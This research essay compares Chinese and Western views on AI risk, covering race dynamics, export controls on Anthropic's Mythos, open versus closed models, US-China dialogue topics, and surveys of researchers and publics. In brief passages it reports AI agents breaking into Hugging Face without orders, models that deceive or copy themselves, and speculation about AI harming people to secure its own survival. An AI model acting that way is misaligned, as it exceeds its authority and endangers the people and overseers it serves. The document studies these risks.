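Governments can cut off models as well as chips. The Next Web reports that in June 2026 Washington blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills. Chinese users lost little because they already could not use Mythos legally, but the decision alarmed people in countries friendly to the United States. Saif Khan, a technology policy specialist, predicts in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world will now lean slightly more towards Chinese open-weight models,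 which anyone can download and run. Ethan Zuckerman makes a similar point in a column summarised in UMass' *Trump administration quarrel with Anthropic helps justify argument for AI sovereignty*.

The argument about dependence is the best supported of the three, and it doesn't require any view about superintelligence. But self-reliance protects a country only from foreign suppliers. A Chinese-made model could still shut down a Chinese power grid by mistake. Cai Cuihong doubts that American pressure automatically makes China stronger. She expects higher costs first and home-grown substitutes later, and warns that poor substitutes could make the technology gap permanent.

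Other countries can apply the same reasoning to China. Axios quotes a warning that developing countries could come to rely on Chinese infrastructure that doesn't work with American systems, a "Huawei model on steroids". Cai Cuihong says China should offer these countries another option without making them dependent on China instead.

### Is falling behind the greater danger?

In the same 2024 collection, Zhang Linghan, who led the university-based draft law, quotes the Party's saying about failing to develop, citing a People's Daily report on Premier Li Qiang's 2023 meeting with German business leaders. Zhang calls China a "leading chaser", ahead of most countries but still pursuing the leader, and concludes that the law should lighten companies' duties and leave them some room for mistakes.

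This reasoning assumes that a rival would use its lead against China, that hurrying would narrow the gap, and that being behind would do more damage than the extra accidents caused by hurrying. American export controls make the fear of coercion reasonable. Whether being behind would do more damage depends on how bad the accidents could be, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose two rival countries each decide whether to hurry or be careful. A country that gets ahead gains 10 points and the other loses 10, but neither gains if they move at the same speed. Each country that hurries also adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would hurt both.

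If each country would lose 100 points in a catastrophe, hurrying adds an expected loss of 5 points and is worth 10, whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore hurry, neither gets ahead, and each faces a 10% chance of losing 100 points. They would do better if both were careful, but each would need a way to check that the other was keeping its word. If each would lose 1,000 points in a catastrophe, hurrying adds an expected loss of 50, so a country should be careful even if its rival isn't.

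Falling behind is therefore the greater danger only if a catastrophe is fairly unlikely or fairly mild. An official who thinks mainly about faulty products and lost jobs can reasonably want to hurry, but one who takes extinction seriously needs a further reason to hurry, such as that a country with a long lead would have time to pause for safety tests.

In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue that comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons exaggerate how similar the technologies are. They also warn that treating China and the United States like Cold War superpowers ignores the rest of the world.

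What China fears falling behind in also matters. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's AI Plus plan doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted attempt to centralise computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require. The plan's targets are for adoption, and a factory can gain a lot from last year's model, so limits on the most powerful new systems might harm China less than the saying suggests. Cyber defence is an exception, because a country without a model as good as Mythos may find the holes in its software later than an attacker with such a model.

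### What Western safety researchers think about a race

The same fear of falling behind is common in the United States, and it divides people who worry about AI safety. Some want America and its allies to win. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described an "entente strategy" in which a group of democracies would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could either become liberal democracies and share the benefits, or face a stronger military coalition. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants to beat China.

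Others want to stop the race. At a conference in Shanghai, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a reporter that he hoped to reduce the "arms race mentality" (Jin, 2025, *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*). Geoffrey Hinton proposed an international safety consortium at the same conference, China Daily reported. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the supposed race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could come true if enough people believe it. MIRI reads Chinese official statements as signs that Beijing might join an agreement on limits.

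Plans to win the AI race make the race harder to end. The entente strategy would give a Chinese reader good reasons to distrust American chips. The Trump administration opened its July 2025 AI plan by saying that the United States was racing for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai had said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails.

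Chinese readers don't dismiss every warning from a rival, though. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports that an influential account on WeChat, China's main messaging app, faithfully summarised an essay by Amodei on the dangers of AI. The account called him "gentle and elegant", even though he supports chip controls against China and the essay describes the Communist Party as a grave threat.

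### Does talk of extinction serve American companies?

Dong Ting of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy starts from a puzzle. If AI really threatens everyone's survival, why do countries sign declarations and then go back to competing? Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, answers that defining the risk has itself become a competition. The argument has three premises:

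1. Nobody can prove which AI risk is the greatest, whereas scientists can measure the blast and fallout of a nuclear weapon.
2. Each definition of the risk benefits somebody.
3. Whoever persuades others to treat a definition as scientific consensus gains influence over technology, markets and even the world order.

Dong concludes that uncertainty has turned risk assessment into "strategic gamesmanship". When Americans talk about existential risk from frontier models, they draw attention to Silicon Valley's products and make its companies look like essential partners in controlling them. Europeans prefer to talk about ethics and trustworthy AI, which suits their experience in regulating data. Dong considers China's position strategic too, since it challenges Western dominance. He also says that computer scientists, philosophers and economists all emphasize the risks that make their own work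 look valuable.

The premises are reasonable, but they don't support Dong's further claim that people now construct stories about risk first and deduce the technical threats afterwards. A company that sells smoke alarms benefits when people are afraid of fire, but houses still burn down, and the fire brigade can tell us how often.

Outsiders can check some AI warnings in the same way. Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing Mythos as powerful, but GovTech assessed the model and found that it wrote working code for cyberattacks on the first attempt more than 83% of the time, according to The Next Web. Chinese scientists have little reason to promote Silicon Valley, yet Carnegie Endowment researchers trace the scientists' concern about extreme risks to the late 2010s. These scientists may gain funding or invitations from their warnings, as Dong would point out. But if every profession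 benefits from its own warnings, we can't use that benefit to tell which warnings are false. The same objection would apply equally to scholars of international security, who gain when people see AI as a contest between states.

American companies have also used rivalry with China to argue against safety rules. In 2024, a campaign website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI plan. Silicon Valley's lobbyists would probably resist rules meant to prevent extinction less if fear of extinction mainly served their industry. Transformer, which collected these examples, discloses that its main funder also finances work on catastrophic risk, but the campaign and OpenAI's proposals are public and can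 be checked directly.

Dong's suspicion applies better to some proposed remedies than to the warnings themselves. Chip controls may slow the spread of dangerous AI, but they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Xinmei Shen (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* that in June 2026 Anthropic restricted access to another model, Claude Fable 5, in ways "targeted at Chinese AI labs", then withdrew part of its enforcement plan after researchers around the world objected. Someone can believe Anthropic's claims about what its models can do and still doubt that the company should decide who gets access to them.

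Dong's puzzle also has a simpler answer. In the two-country example, both countries know the risk but hurry because neither can rely on the other to slow down. Countries have also struggled to cooperate on climate change, which Dong cites as a danger with measurable indicators and a solid scientific consensus.

Dong accepts that calling a risk constructed "doesn't mean denying reality", and still wants technical research and practical safeguards. Dong suggests that countries try different rules and learn from the results, instead of making one global agreement. This approach would work for rules on biased hiring software, but a country that tried weak rules on engineered pathogens could harm all the others before anyone learned from the results.

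### How legal scholars build sovereignty into law

Shen Wei, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, thinks rivalry makes AI harder to regulate. Regulators already face the Collingridge dilemma, a choice between acting too early and acting too late. In *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, Shen argues that governments' own policies add a second version of this dilemma.

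International law puts few limits on what a government may call a security risk, so governments can justify export controls, subsidies, investment screening and sanctions as protection even when their aim is to gain an advantage. These measures restrict innovation early on and later prevent countries from learning from one another's regulation. If American and Chinese officials stop exchanging accident reports, for instance, each side may have to suffer the same accident before it writes a rule.

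Shen proposes stronger international law, international networks of technical experts, and more active rule-making by individual states. The networks could help regulators learn sooner, but more active rule-making could worsen the competition Shen criticises, because every state that tries to shape the rules joins it. Shen mostly blames the United States and the European Union, although China also subsidises its industry and reviews data exports on security grounds.

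In *人工智能国际法与国内法的双向互动* (2025), Shen and the doctoral student Chenxu Anli describe two ways domestic AI rules take effect abroad. A government can apply its law directly to foreigners, which Chinese writers often call "long-arm jurisdiction" when the United States does it. Its law can also become a model for others, as Shen and Chenxu think the EU's AI Act did for a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights.

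Some Chinese scholars want China to use international bodies to "export" domestic rules that work well. They consider speed China's main advantage, since officials took only about three months to turn draft rules on generative AI into final ones in 2023. They openly hope to increase China's discourse power. But they admit that China has not yet written many of the principles it promotes abroad into its own law, which makes those principles harder to export.

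Yang Jianjun and Han Xuzhi, who worked on the university draft, would also use the direct route. They want the law to cover AI activities abroad that may affect China's national security, public interest or citizens' rights. Han notes that the EU's AI Act also covers foreign systems if people use their output in Europe. The "may affect" test is broad and might cover an American laboratory whose model could attack Chinese power stations. But Chinese courts would have trouble enforcing a judgment against a laboratory with no staff or property in China.

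Lawyers outside universities have put the case more bluntly. In March 2025 Zhang Yi, a partner at the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, said that AI legislation "needs to counter foreign containment" and establish China's own principles (Cao, 2025, *Guardrails needed for AI growth*). He was speaking as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body. His other proposals were moderate. He wanted regulators to classify AI by risk, try out rules in pilot schemes and make companies accountable for harm.

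### AI safety as a global public good

China's official position is that AI safety is a global public good, so a few countries should not monopolise decisions about it. Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't reduce what is available to others and nobody can be excluded. Protection from an AI catastrophe fits this definition well. If Chinese researchers found and published a reliable way to stop models from deceiving their testers, people in Kenya and Canada would be safer too. Countries tend to spend too little on such goods because each hopes that others will pay, which is a good argument for sharing the cost.

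Chinese writers usually add a second aim, access to AI for developing countries. In *AI Governance Pursues Balanced Development and Security*, Jiang (2026) presents open models such as DeepSeek's as an option for these countries, alongside China's plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. More than 140 countries co-sponsored China's 2024 United Nations resolution on helping other countries build AI capacity, according to Shen and Chenxu.

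Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin of Fudan University connect access with sovereignty in *“主权人工智能”在“全球南方”的兴起及中国的合作应对* (2026). They use the term "sovereign AI" for state-led efforts to balance industry and security at home while gaining independence and influence abroad. Drawing on Brazil and Indonesia, they argue that these efforts help developing countries protect their security and keep others from setting all the technical standards. They want China to support such efforts with open models that each country runs on its own computers.

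However, access and safety can conflict. A freely downloadable model resembles a public good because nobody, including terrorists, can be excluded from using it. A government that wants both access and safety must decide which models are safe enough to release freely.

### Closed American models and open Chinese ones

Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected users, including the American and British governments and companies such as Amazon, Apple and Google. A June 2026 commentary in China-US Focus calls this an "exclusive AI club" that preserves American leadership by shutting most countries out, and concludes that China urgently needs AI it can control. The security concern is real, because users with access can find and repair weaknesses in their software while organizations without it, such as a bank in Jakarta, have to wait.

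Some Chinese commentators were more sympathetic. One, translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, describes the limited release as a bet that a company can warn people about a dangerous capability without giving them access to it. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, but users can inspect it, adapt it and keep it running whatever Washington or Beijing decides.

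Western critics also dislike the closed approach. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies, while doing little to fix the weak software that makes AI cyberattacks dangerous.

China may not keep its commitment to openness if its models catch up with American ones. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report of 7 July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. A country whose models are behind loses little by sharing them, because openness wins users and gives away few dangerous abilities that others lack. A Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos would give Beijing the same reasons for secrecy that Washington had. Developing countries would then find out whether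 China is a more dependable supplier of AI than the United States.

### Subjects for talks

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, company papers and the two scholars' drafts. The researchers marked 430 passages about AI risks or governance and judged how far the two countries agreed on each subject.

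| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems; too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; systems that fail in unusual conditions or can't be explained | Testing; outside audits; licences or registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Liability; risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; pilot schemes |

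Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss how to test models for abilities that threaten national security, and how to keep such models away from terrorists and criminals. Both countries worry about the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Standards bodies could discuss reliability, and companies could agree on ways to label AI-generated content. Siddiqui and colleagues would leave newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain size, to unofficial meetings of experts.

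Chinese and American institutions can agree that a subject is a concern but have different ideas about it. In 2024 a Chinese testing body listed hazardous chemicals under illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. Its testers wanted to know whether a model would produce forbidden text, while Biden administration officials wanted to know how much more a model would help somebody build a weapon than an internet search would.

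The study is also dated. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's AI order, which has since been revoked. Chinese interest in dangerous capabilities has grown, as the latest AI Safety Governance Framework shows. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the subjects with the most agreement are not necessarily the most urgent.

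More recent proposals concentrate on the larger dangers. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, suggests joint risk assessments, cooperation against malicious users and more academic exchange. Cai Cuihong, who called guardrails a responsibility of both countries in *Shared safety responsibility* (2026), looks for cross-border problems that the two governments can work on without revealing their most sensitive technology. The most urgent, in her view, is keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, a principle Biden and Xi Jinping had already agreed on. She also proposes common methods for testing whether AI agents depart from people's goals, a promise not to attack hospitals or power grids with AI, and a channel for reporting serious accidents. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network without orders, as OpenAI's broke into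 Hugging Face, Washington could use that channel to tell Beijing that the break-in was not an attack.

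## What do surveys and text studies show?

Web searches in Chinese and English found no published survey that asked Chinese economists or legal scholars, as groups, about AI risk. It is therefore unclear what share of Chinese economists worry about extinction, or whether Cai Fang and Sun Xiaoxia are typical of their colleagues. The available studies cover other groups, such as policy advisers, students and AI researchers.

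### Polls of economists and lawyers

A financial news company regularly polls chief economists in China about the economy, as in Yicai Global's *China’s Economic Growth Likely Slowed to 4.5% in Second Quarter*. A question about AI risk would be easy to add, although many chief economists work for banks and brokerages rather than universities.

Chinese lawyers have answered questions about AI as a tool. In a LexisNexis survey of 404 legal professionals in mainland China, 88% used AI tools, according to Caixin Global's *Legal Professionals See a Case for AI, but It's Not Ironclad* (2025). Wolters Kluwer's *Navigating compliance, ethics, and trust risks in the global legal industry* (2026) reports that Chinese legal professionals have some of the world's strongest concerns about data privacy, compliance and trust. LexisNexis and Wolters Kluwer both sell software to lawyers. A lawyer who worries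 that a chatbot will leak a client's file may have no opinion on whether people could lose control of AI.

Surveys of economists elsewhere have mostly covered growth and work. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts for the US economy from academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. According to Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026), the experts expected that if AI advances very fast, growth would reach levels last seen around the Second World War and a smaller share of people would work. The Kent Clark Center asked its panel of economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment within ten years, hurt the earnings of many highly skilled workers, or make the returns to education less certain.

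These questions are close to Cai Fang's. If pollsters ask economists in China or elsewhere only about jobs and growth, the answers can't show how much those economists worry about extinction.

### Twelve policy advisers

The survey closest to Chinese policymaking is also the smallest. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes asking about 12 people who inform Chinese regulation and company policy to rank seven AI risks by how much each worried them over the coming decade. In early 2024, the effect on jobs came sixth. In early 2026, after the Wuhan robotaxi dispute and several years of weak hiring, it came second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other risks.

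Catastrophic risk was one of the seven options, but Sheehan doesn't report its rank. In 2026 it must have been third or lower, well behind the top two. In 2024 it could have held any rank except sixth.

An adviser who is very worried about all seven risks still has to put one of them last, so a low rank would not prove that these advisers dismiss catastrophe. The group is also so small that if one of 12 people moves the jobs risk from seventh place to first, its average rank improves by half a place. A rise from sixth to second probably required several people to change their minds, or different people to take part. Sheehan calls the exercise "very unscientific" but trusts the result on jobs, partly because policy documents and state media changed in the same direction.

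### Students at two elite universities

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University from 18 to 20 April 2024. They recruited through online forums open only to current students and paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan. Many of these students will probably become influential, and some may become economists or legal scholars.

The table sets their answers beside those of American adults in polls from 2022 and 2023, which Corvino and Li cite for comparison.

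| Subject | Chinese students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% agree | 35% see more benefits than drawbacks |
| Pausing large AI systems for six months | 35% support, 43% oppose | 51–61% support |
| AI as a threat to the human race | 17% agree | 44% say very or somewhat likely |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than people | 50% agree | 67% say at least moderately likely |
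| Government regulation of AI | 85% support | 55–82% support |
| AI's effects on daily life | 49% worry little or not at all | 72% worry little or not at all |

The students were more hopeful about AI than American adults and less inclined to pause it, but they worried more about its effects on their own lives and wanted the government to regulate it at least as much. Respondents to a Chinese poll by Zeng Yi's Center for Long-term AI showed a similar combination of views. About 91% wanted a compulsory framework for ethics, safety and governance, while 27% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

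The students also ranked possible causes of human extinction. AI with the wrong goals came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also put AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question.

When Corvino and Li asked students which of AI's risks concerned them most, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-choice votes, behind surveillance and loss of privacy. In the full rankings, it came third, behind misinformation. A student can think that nuclear war is likelier than AI to end humanity and still consider extinction one of the most worrying things AI could do. Quoting only the ranking of AI against other threats to humanity would therefore make the students look less concerned than they were.

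The second ranking can't be compared directly with Sheehan's because the reported options included wealth inequality but not job loss, so students could not have ranked unemployment first.

A random sample of 1,028 people would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, but these students volunteered, so the real error could be larger. They also gave their WeChat IDs to get paid, which may have discouraged answers that could displease the authorities. Corvino and Li think this matters most for the questions on government regulation and cooperation with the United States. But the students' most common first choice was surveillance, an awkward subject in China, so at least some of them seem to have answered frankly.

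### What the public thinks of AI's benefits

Larger polls confirm that the Chinese public is more positive about AI than the American public. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, 69% of people in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026) quotes a New York Times article that reported these figures. The polling company Ipsos found a similar gap in 2022, with 78% in China and 35% in the United States. KPMG and Ipsos ran separate polls, so the lower Chinese figure in 2025 doesn't prove that enthusiasm there is fading.

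The poll doesn't fully support the blog's title, because people's views on whether the benefits outweigh the risks don't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone willing to take Charles Jones's one-in-three gamble, for example, could think extinction quite likely and still tell a pollster that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The public's answers are also a poor guide to what experts think. In a University College London survey of AI researchers around the world, 87% said the benefits of AI are at least equal to the risks. Most of these researchers work outside China, but their views on this question are much closer to the Chinese public's than to the American public's.

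### Are AI researchers worried about extinction?

Two large surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 published AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Roughly 40% of them gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). The median estimates of 5% and 10% that Jones uses come from this survey.

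In the University College London survey, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026) instead asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024, they emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, read the 3,718 answers to this question and sorted them into categories.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
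|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

Both results can be true of the same people. Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 90% chance of causing a wave of fraud. A pollster who asks for the probability of extinction gets a median answer of 5%, and could report that AI researchers see a serious risk of extinction. If another pollster asks for their one main worry, all 100 might name fraud, and that pollster could report that none of them considers extinction a chief concern.

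When asked what worries them, most people are probably more likely to name something they have seen happen or expect soon than to multiply probabilities by deaths. A strict cost-benefit analyst would answer the second question differently, because a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which is far worse than almost any amount of fraud.

The form of the question also affects the answers. The 2023 question raised extinction with people who might not have thought of it, and a polite respondent may write 5% rather than zero. An open question avoids this, but a researcher who can give only one answer will leave out every other worry. For example, only 7.1% named jobs, but this doesn't mean the other 93% think AI can't cause unemployment.

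The 3% figure also depends on how the researchers categorized the answers. The 2023 question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues counted disempowerment, alignment and control separately. The three related categories add up to at most 8.4%, because one answer could belong to several. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that more people worried about controlling advanced AI than about extinction. The main finding still holds, because even 8.4% is a small minority.

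Both surveys are open to fair criticism of their methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 survey came from an organisation focused on existential risk, and that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they could predict the future. Their own survey had a response rate of only 7.6%, and people interested in the social effects of AI may have been more willing to reply. Both surveys also predate the attack on Hugging Face, which could have changed some answers.

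About 8% of the respondents who told O'Donovan and colleagues where they worked named China, or roughly 300 people. The survey was only in English, and the published analysis compares worries by gender, employer and attitudes to AI, but not between China and the West. Comparing these respondents with their Western peers could be informative, since they share a profession.

In a more recent study, conducted in late 2025, 272 specialists from 37 countries rated the severity of 24 AI risks, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) lists dangerous capabilities among the likely sources of the most severe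 harm over the next five years.

In *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), the experts see a more than 10% chance of catastrophe from each of 18 risks in that period if governments and companies carry on as usual. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one such catastrophe would be about 85%. This is not a forecast of extinction, because the experts' definition of catastrophe includes a loss of more than $100 billion, which a very large cyberattack could cause without killing anyone.

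### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

Field wanted to know why experts disagree so much about existential risk. He surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academics, and asked how well they knew certain ideas from safety research. Only 21% had a good or fair knowledge of instrumental convergence, the argument about resources and off switches. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" the idea, which understates how many recognised it.)

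Respondents who knew the safety literature tended to be more worried. For example, 41% of those less familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the idea.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but his evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. The correlation may also arise because worried people read more about safety.

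He also ran an experiment that counts against his explanation. Each participant read one of four short passages, including a warning by Stuart Russell, a dramatic scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. People can learn only so much about alignment from a short passage, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, a clear explanation from a leading scientist should have had some visible effect.

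The sample was small and only about one in ten people replied. Of those who did, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. Somebody can hold both opinions, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve study.

Field's finding that many AI experts know little about safety research is useful for the comparison with China. If most of Field's respondents could not explain instrumental convergence, a Chinese labour economist who never mentions it has not necessarily considered and rejected it. Nobody has put Field's questions to Chinese economists or lawyers.

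### What leaders in both countries have said

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by scientists, officials and institutions in both countries. For China, they searched for the Chinese terms for general AI, existential risk and alignment. They gave priority to officials and to senior academics who advise the government.

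Prominent people in both China and the United States have acknowledged extreme risks from AI. Fang Binxing, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist, wrote in 2020 that AI systems might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". Zhang Ya-Qin, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua, compared AI to nuclear technology and said humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium. In the United States, Dario Amodei told a Senate committee about existential risk, and Congressman Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance deserved attention.

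The Chinese material also included official requirements for generative AI. The standards committee TC260 told service providers to be careful with models that could deceive people or copy or modify themselves. The document also covered political content, a concern with no equivalent in the collection's American material.

Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common such views are. They describe their method as subjective and don't claim that their survey is complete.

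All the Chinese people quoted in the collection are scientists or engineers. It is therefore good evidence that some influential people in China take extreme risks seriously, but it provides no evidence about economists or legal scholars.

### What Chinese media leave out of Western essays

In May 2026, AI Frontiers published an analysis of how 61 articles and posts from mainland China covered four Western essays on advanced AI. The essays were Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, the scenario *AI 2027*, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes that rival states deter one another from building superintelligence. *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay each attracted more than 20 articles and posts and probably over a million readers.

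The analyst classified 85% of the items as neutral because their writers took no position on the essay. AI Frontiers describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic. Readers could learn the Western arguments from it, but a writer who summarises an argument without comment may not agree with it. Most of the coverage came from technology accounts and commercial news sites, so it reveals little about what scholars think.

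Rivalry between China and the United States is central to all four essays, but only 43% of the items mentioned it. The share was 60% for *AI 2027*, whose story is about a race between the two countries, and 18% for Amodei's essay.

Some of the changes were small. One translator replaced "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) with "large state entities". A popular technology account left the events involving China out of its summary of the *AI 2027* timeline. The financial news site Wall Street News published an almost complete translation of Amodei's essay but cut the paragraph that singles out the Party as a threat.

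The original essays are freely accessible in China, so AI Frontiers thinks writers and editors probably made these cuts without specific orders. A Chinese reader could still learn a good deal about Amodei's fears of powerful AI without learning that he also fears the Chinese government. The omissions also affect how researchers should interpret Chinese texts, because an author who doesn't mention a political danger may not believe in it or may have decided not to publish the thought.

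### How far each source can be trusted

| Source | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues | How economists and four other groups expect AI to affect the US economy | What Chinese economists think |
| Sheehan | Worry about jobs rose among about 12 Chinese policy advisers between 2024 and 2026 | Where they rank catastrophe, or what their profession thinks |
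| Corvino and Li | In April 2024, students at two elite universities were hopeful about AI and wanted regulation | What Chinese scholars or the wider public think |
| KPMG, quoted by New Savanna | People in China were more positive about AI than Americans in 2025 | How likely either public thinks a catastrophe is |
| AI Impacts' 2023 survey | Many AI researchers see a real chance of extinction or disempowerment when asked for a number | Whether their numbers are right, or whether extinction is their main worry |
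| O'Donovan and colleagues | Few AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry in mid-2024 | That the others consider it impossible |
| Noetel | International experts expect serious harm from many AI risks within five years | A forecast of extinction |
| Field | Many AI experts don't know basic ideas from safety research | That ignorance causes their scepticism |
| Wasil and Durgin | Some prominent people in both countries acknowledge extreme risks | How common this view is in either country |
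| AI Frontiers | Western safety arguments reach a large Chinese audience, often without the passages on China | Whether readers or writers agree with them |

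## Do the differences come from country, profession or politics?

Cai Fang, a Chinese economist, and Evan Hubinger, a Western alignment researcher, differ in both country and profession, so either could explain any disagreement between them about AI risk. Two other groups help separate these explanations. Chinese AI scientists share Cai's country but not his training, while Western economists and lawyers share the professions of the Chinese scholars but work under different governments.

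### Chinese AI scientists

Zeng Yi, now a professor at Renmin University, told the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026 that the risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction had always existed. He added that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI (Guancha.cn, *“AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在”*, 2026).

Logogram traces similar warnings from three other senior scientists over several years. One is Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. In 2015 he wrote that machines might soon surpass the human brain and that nobody yet knew "whether we'll encounter angels or devils". In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models. He later changed his emphasis, saying that one shouldn't blunt a spear for being too sharp but should build stronger shields, though his academy has produced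 little research on such defences.

Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should improve at the same rate, so that progress follows a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua helped found AI research in China in 1978. He told a conference in 2022 that scientists had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines became about as intelligent as people, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks are hard to control, which is a much milder problem than an AI takeover. He has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a consciousness of its own. Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI safeguards, so he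 has a commercial reason to stress the risks.

Logogram chose Huang, Zhou and Zhang partly because they are among the most vocal Chinese scientists on safety. They are good evidence that a Chinese scientist can hold these views and keep a senior post, but we can't infer from them how many of their colleagues agree.

Some of the Chinese scientists and policy scholars who are worried about AI lead the China AI Safety and Development Association. They launched it on the sidelines of an international AI summit in Paris, and its listed address is at Tsinghua. Its members include universities, state-backed laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues were surprised that one member is an industrial development body with little connection to AI, and suggest it may be there to balance the members who care most about safety. They believe the founders are genuinely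 concerned about catastrophe, but the government supports the association mainly because it wants to take part in international talks.

### Western economists and lawyers

Many Western economists share their Chinese colleagues' priorities. In 2026 Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson wrote about how to build AI that makes workers' skills more valuable instead of replacing them. Cai Fang could have chosen the same subject. The ShanghaiTech policy note took its main proposals from Acemoglu.

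Some have also considered extinction. The economist Joshua Gans attended a conference on transformative AI at which Charles Jones presented his work on safety spending. Quite a few participants, more of them from Silicon Valley than not, thought superintelligent AI would quite possibly kill everyone. Gans replied with an argument about incentives:

1. People are not slowing AI down, because it is too valuable economically.
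2. A superintelligent AI would kill people because it believed they threatened its existence.
3. People have no reason to threaten something so valuable, so the AI would have no need to kill them.

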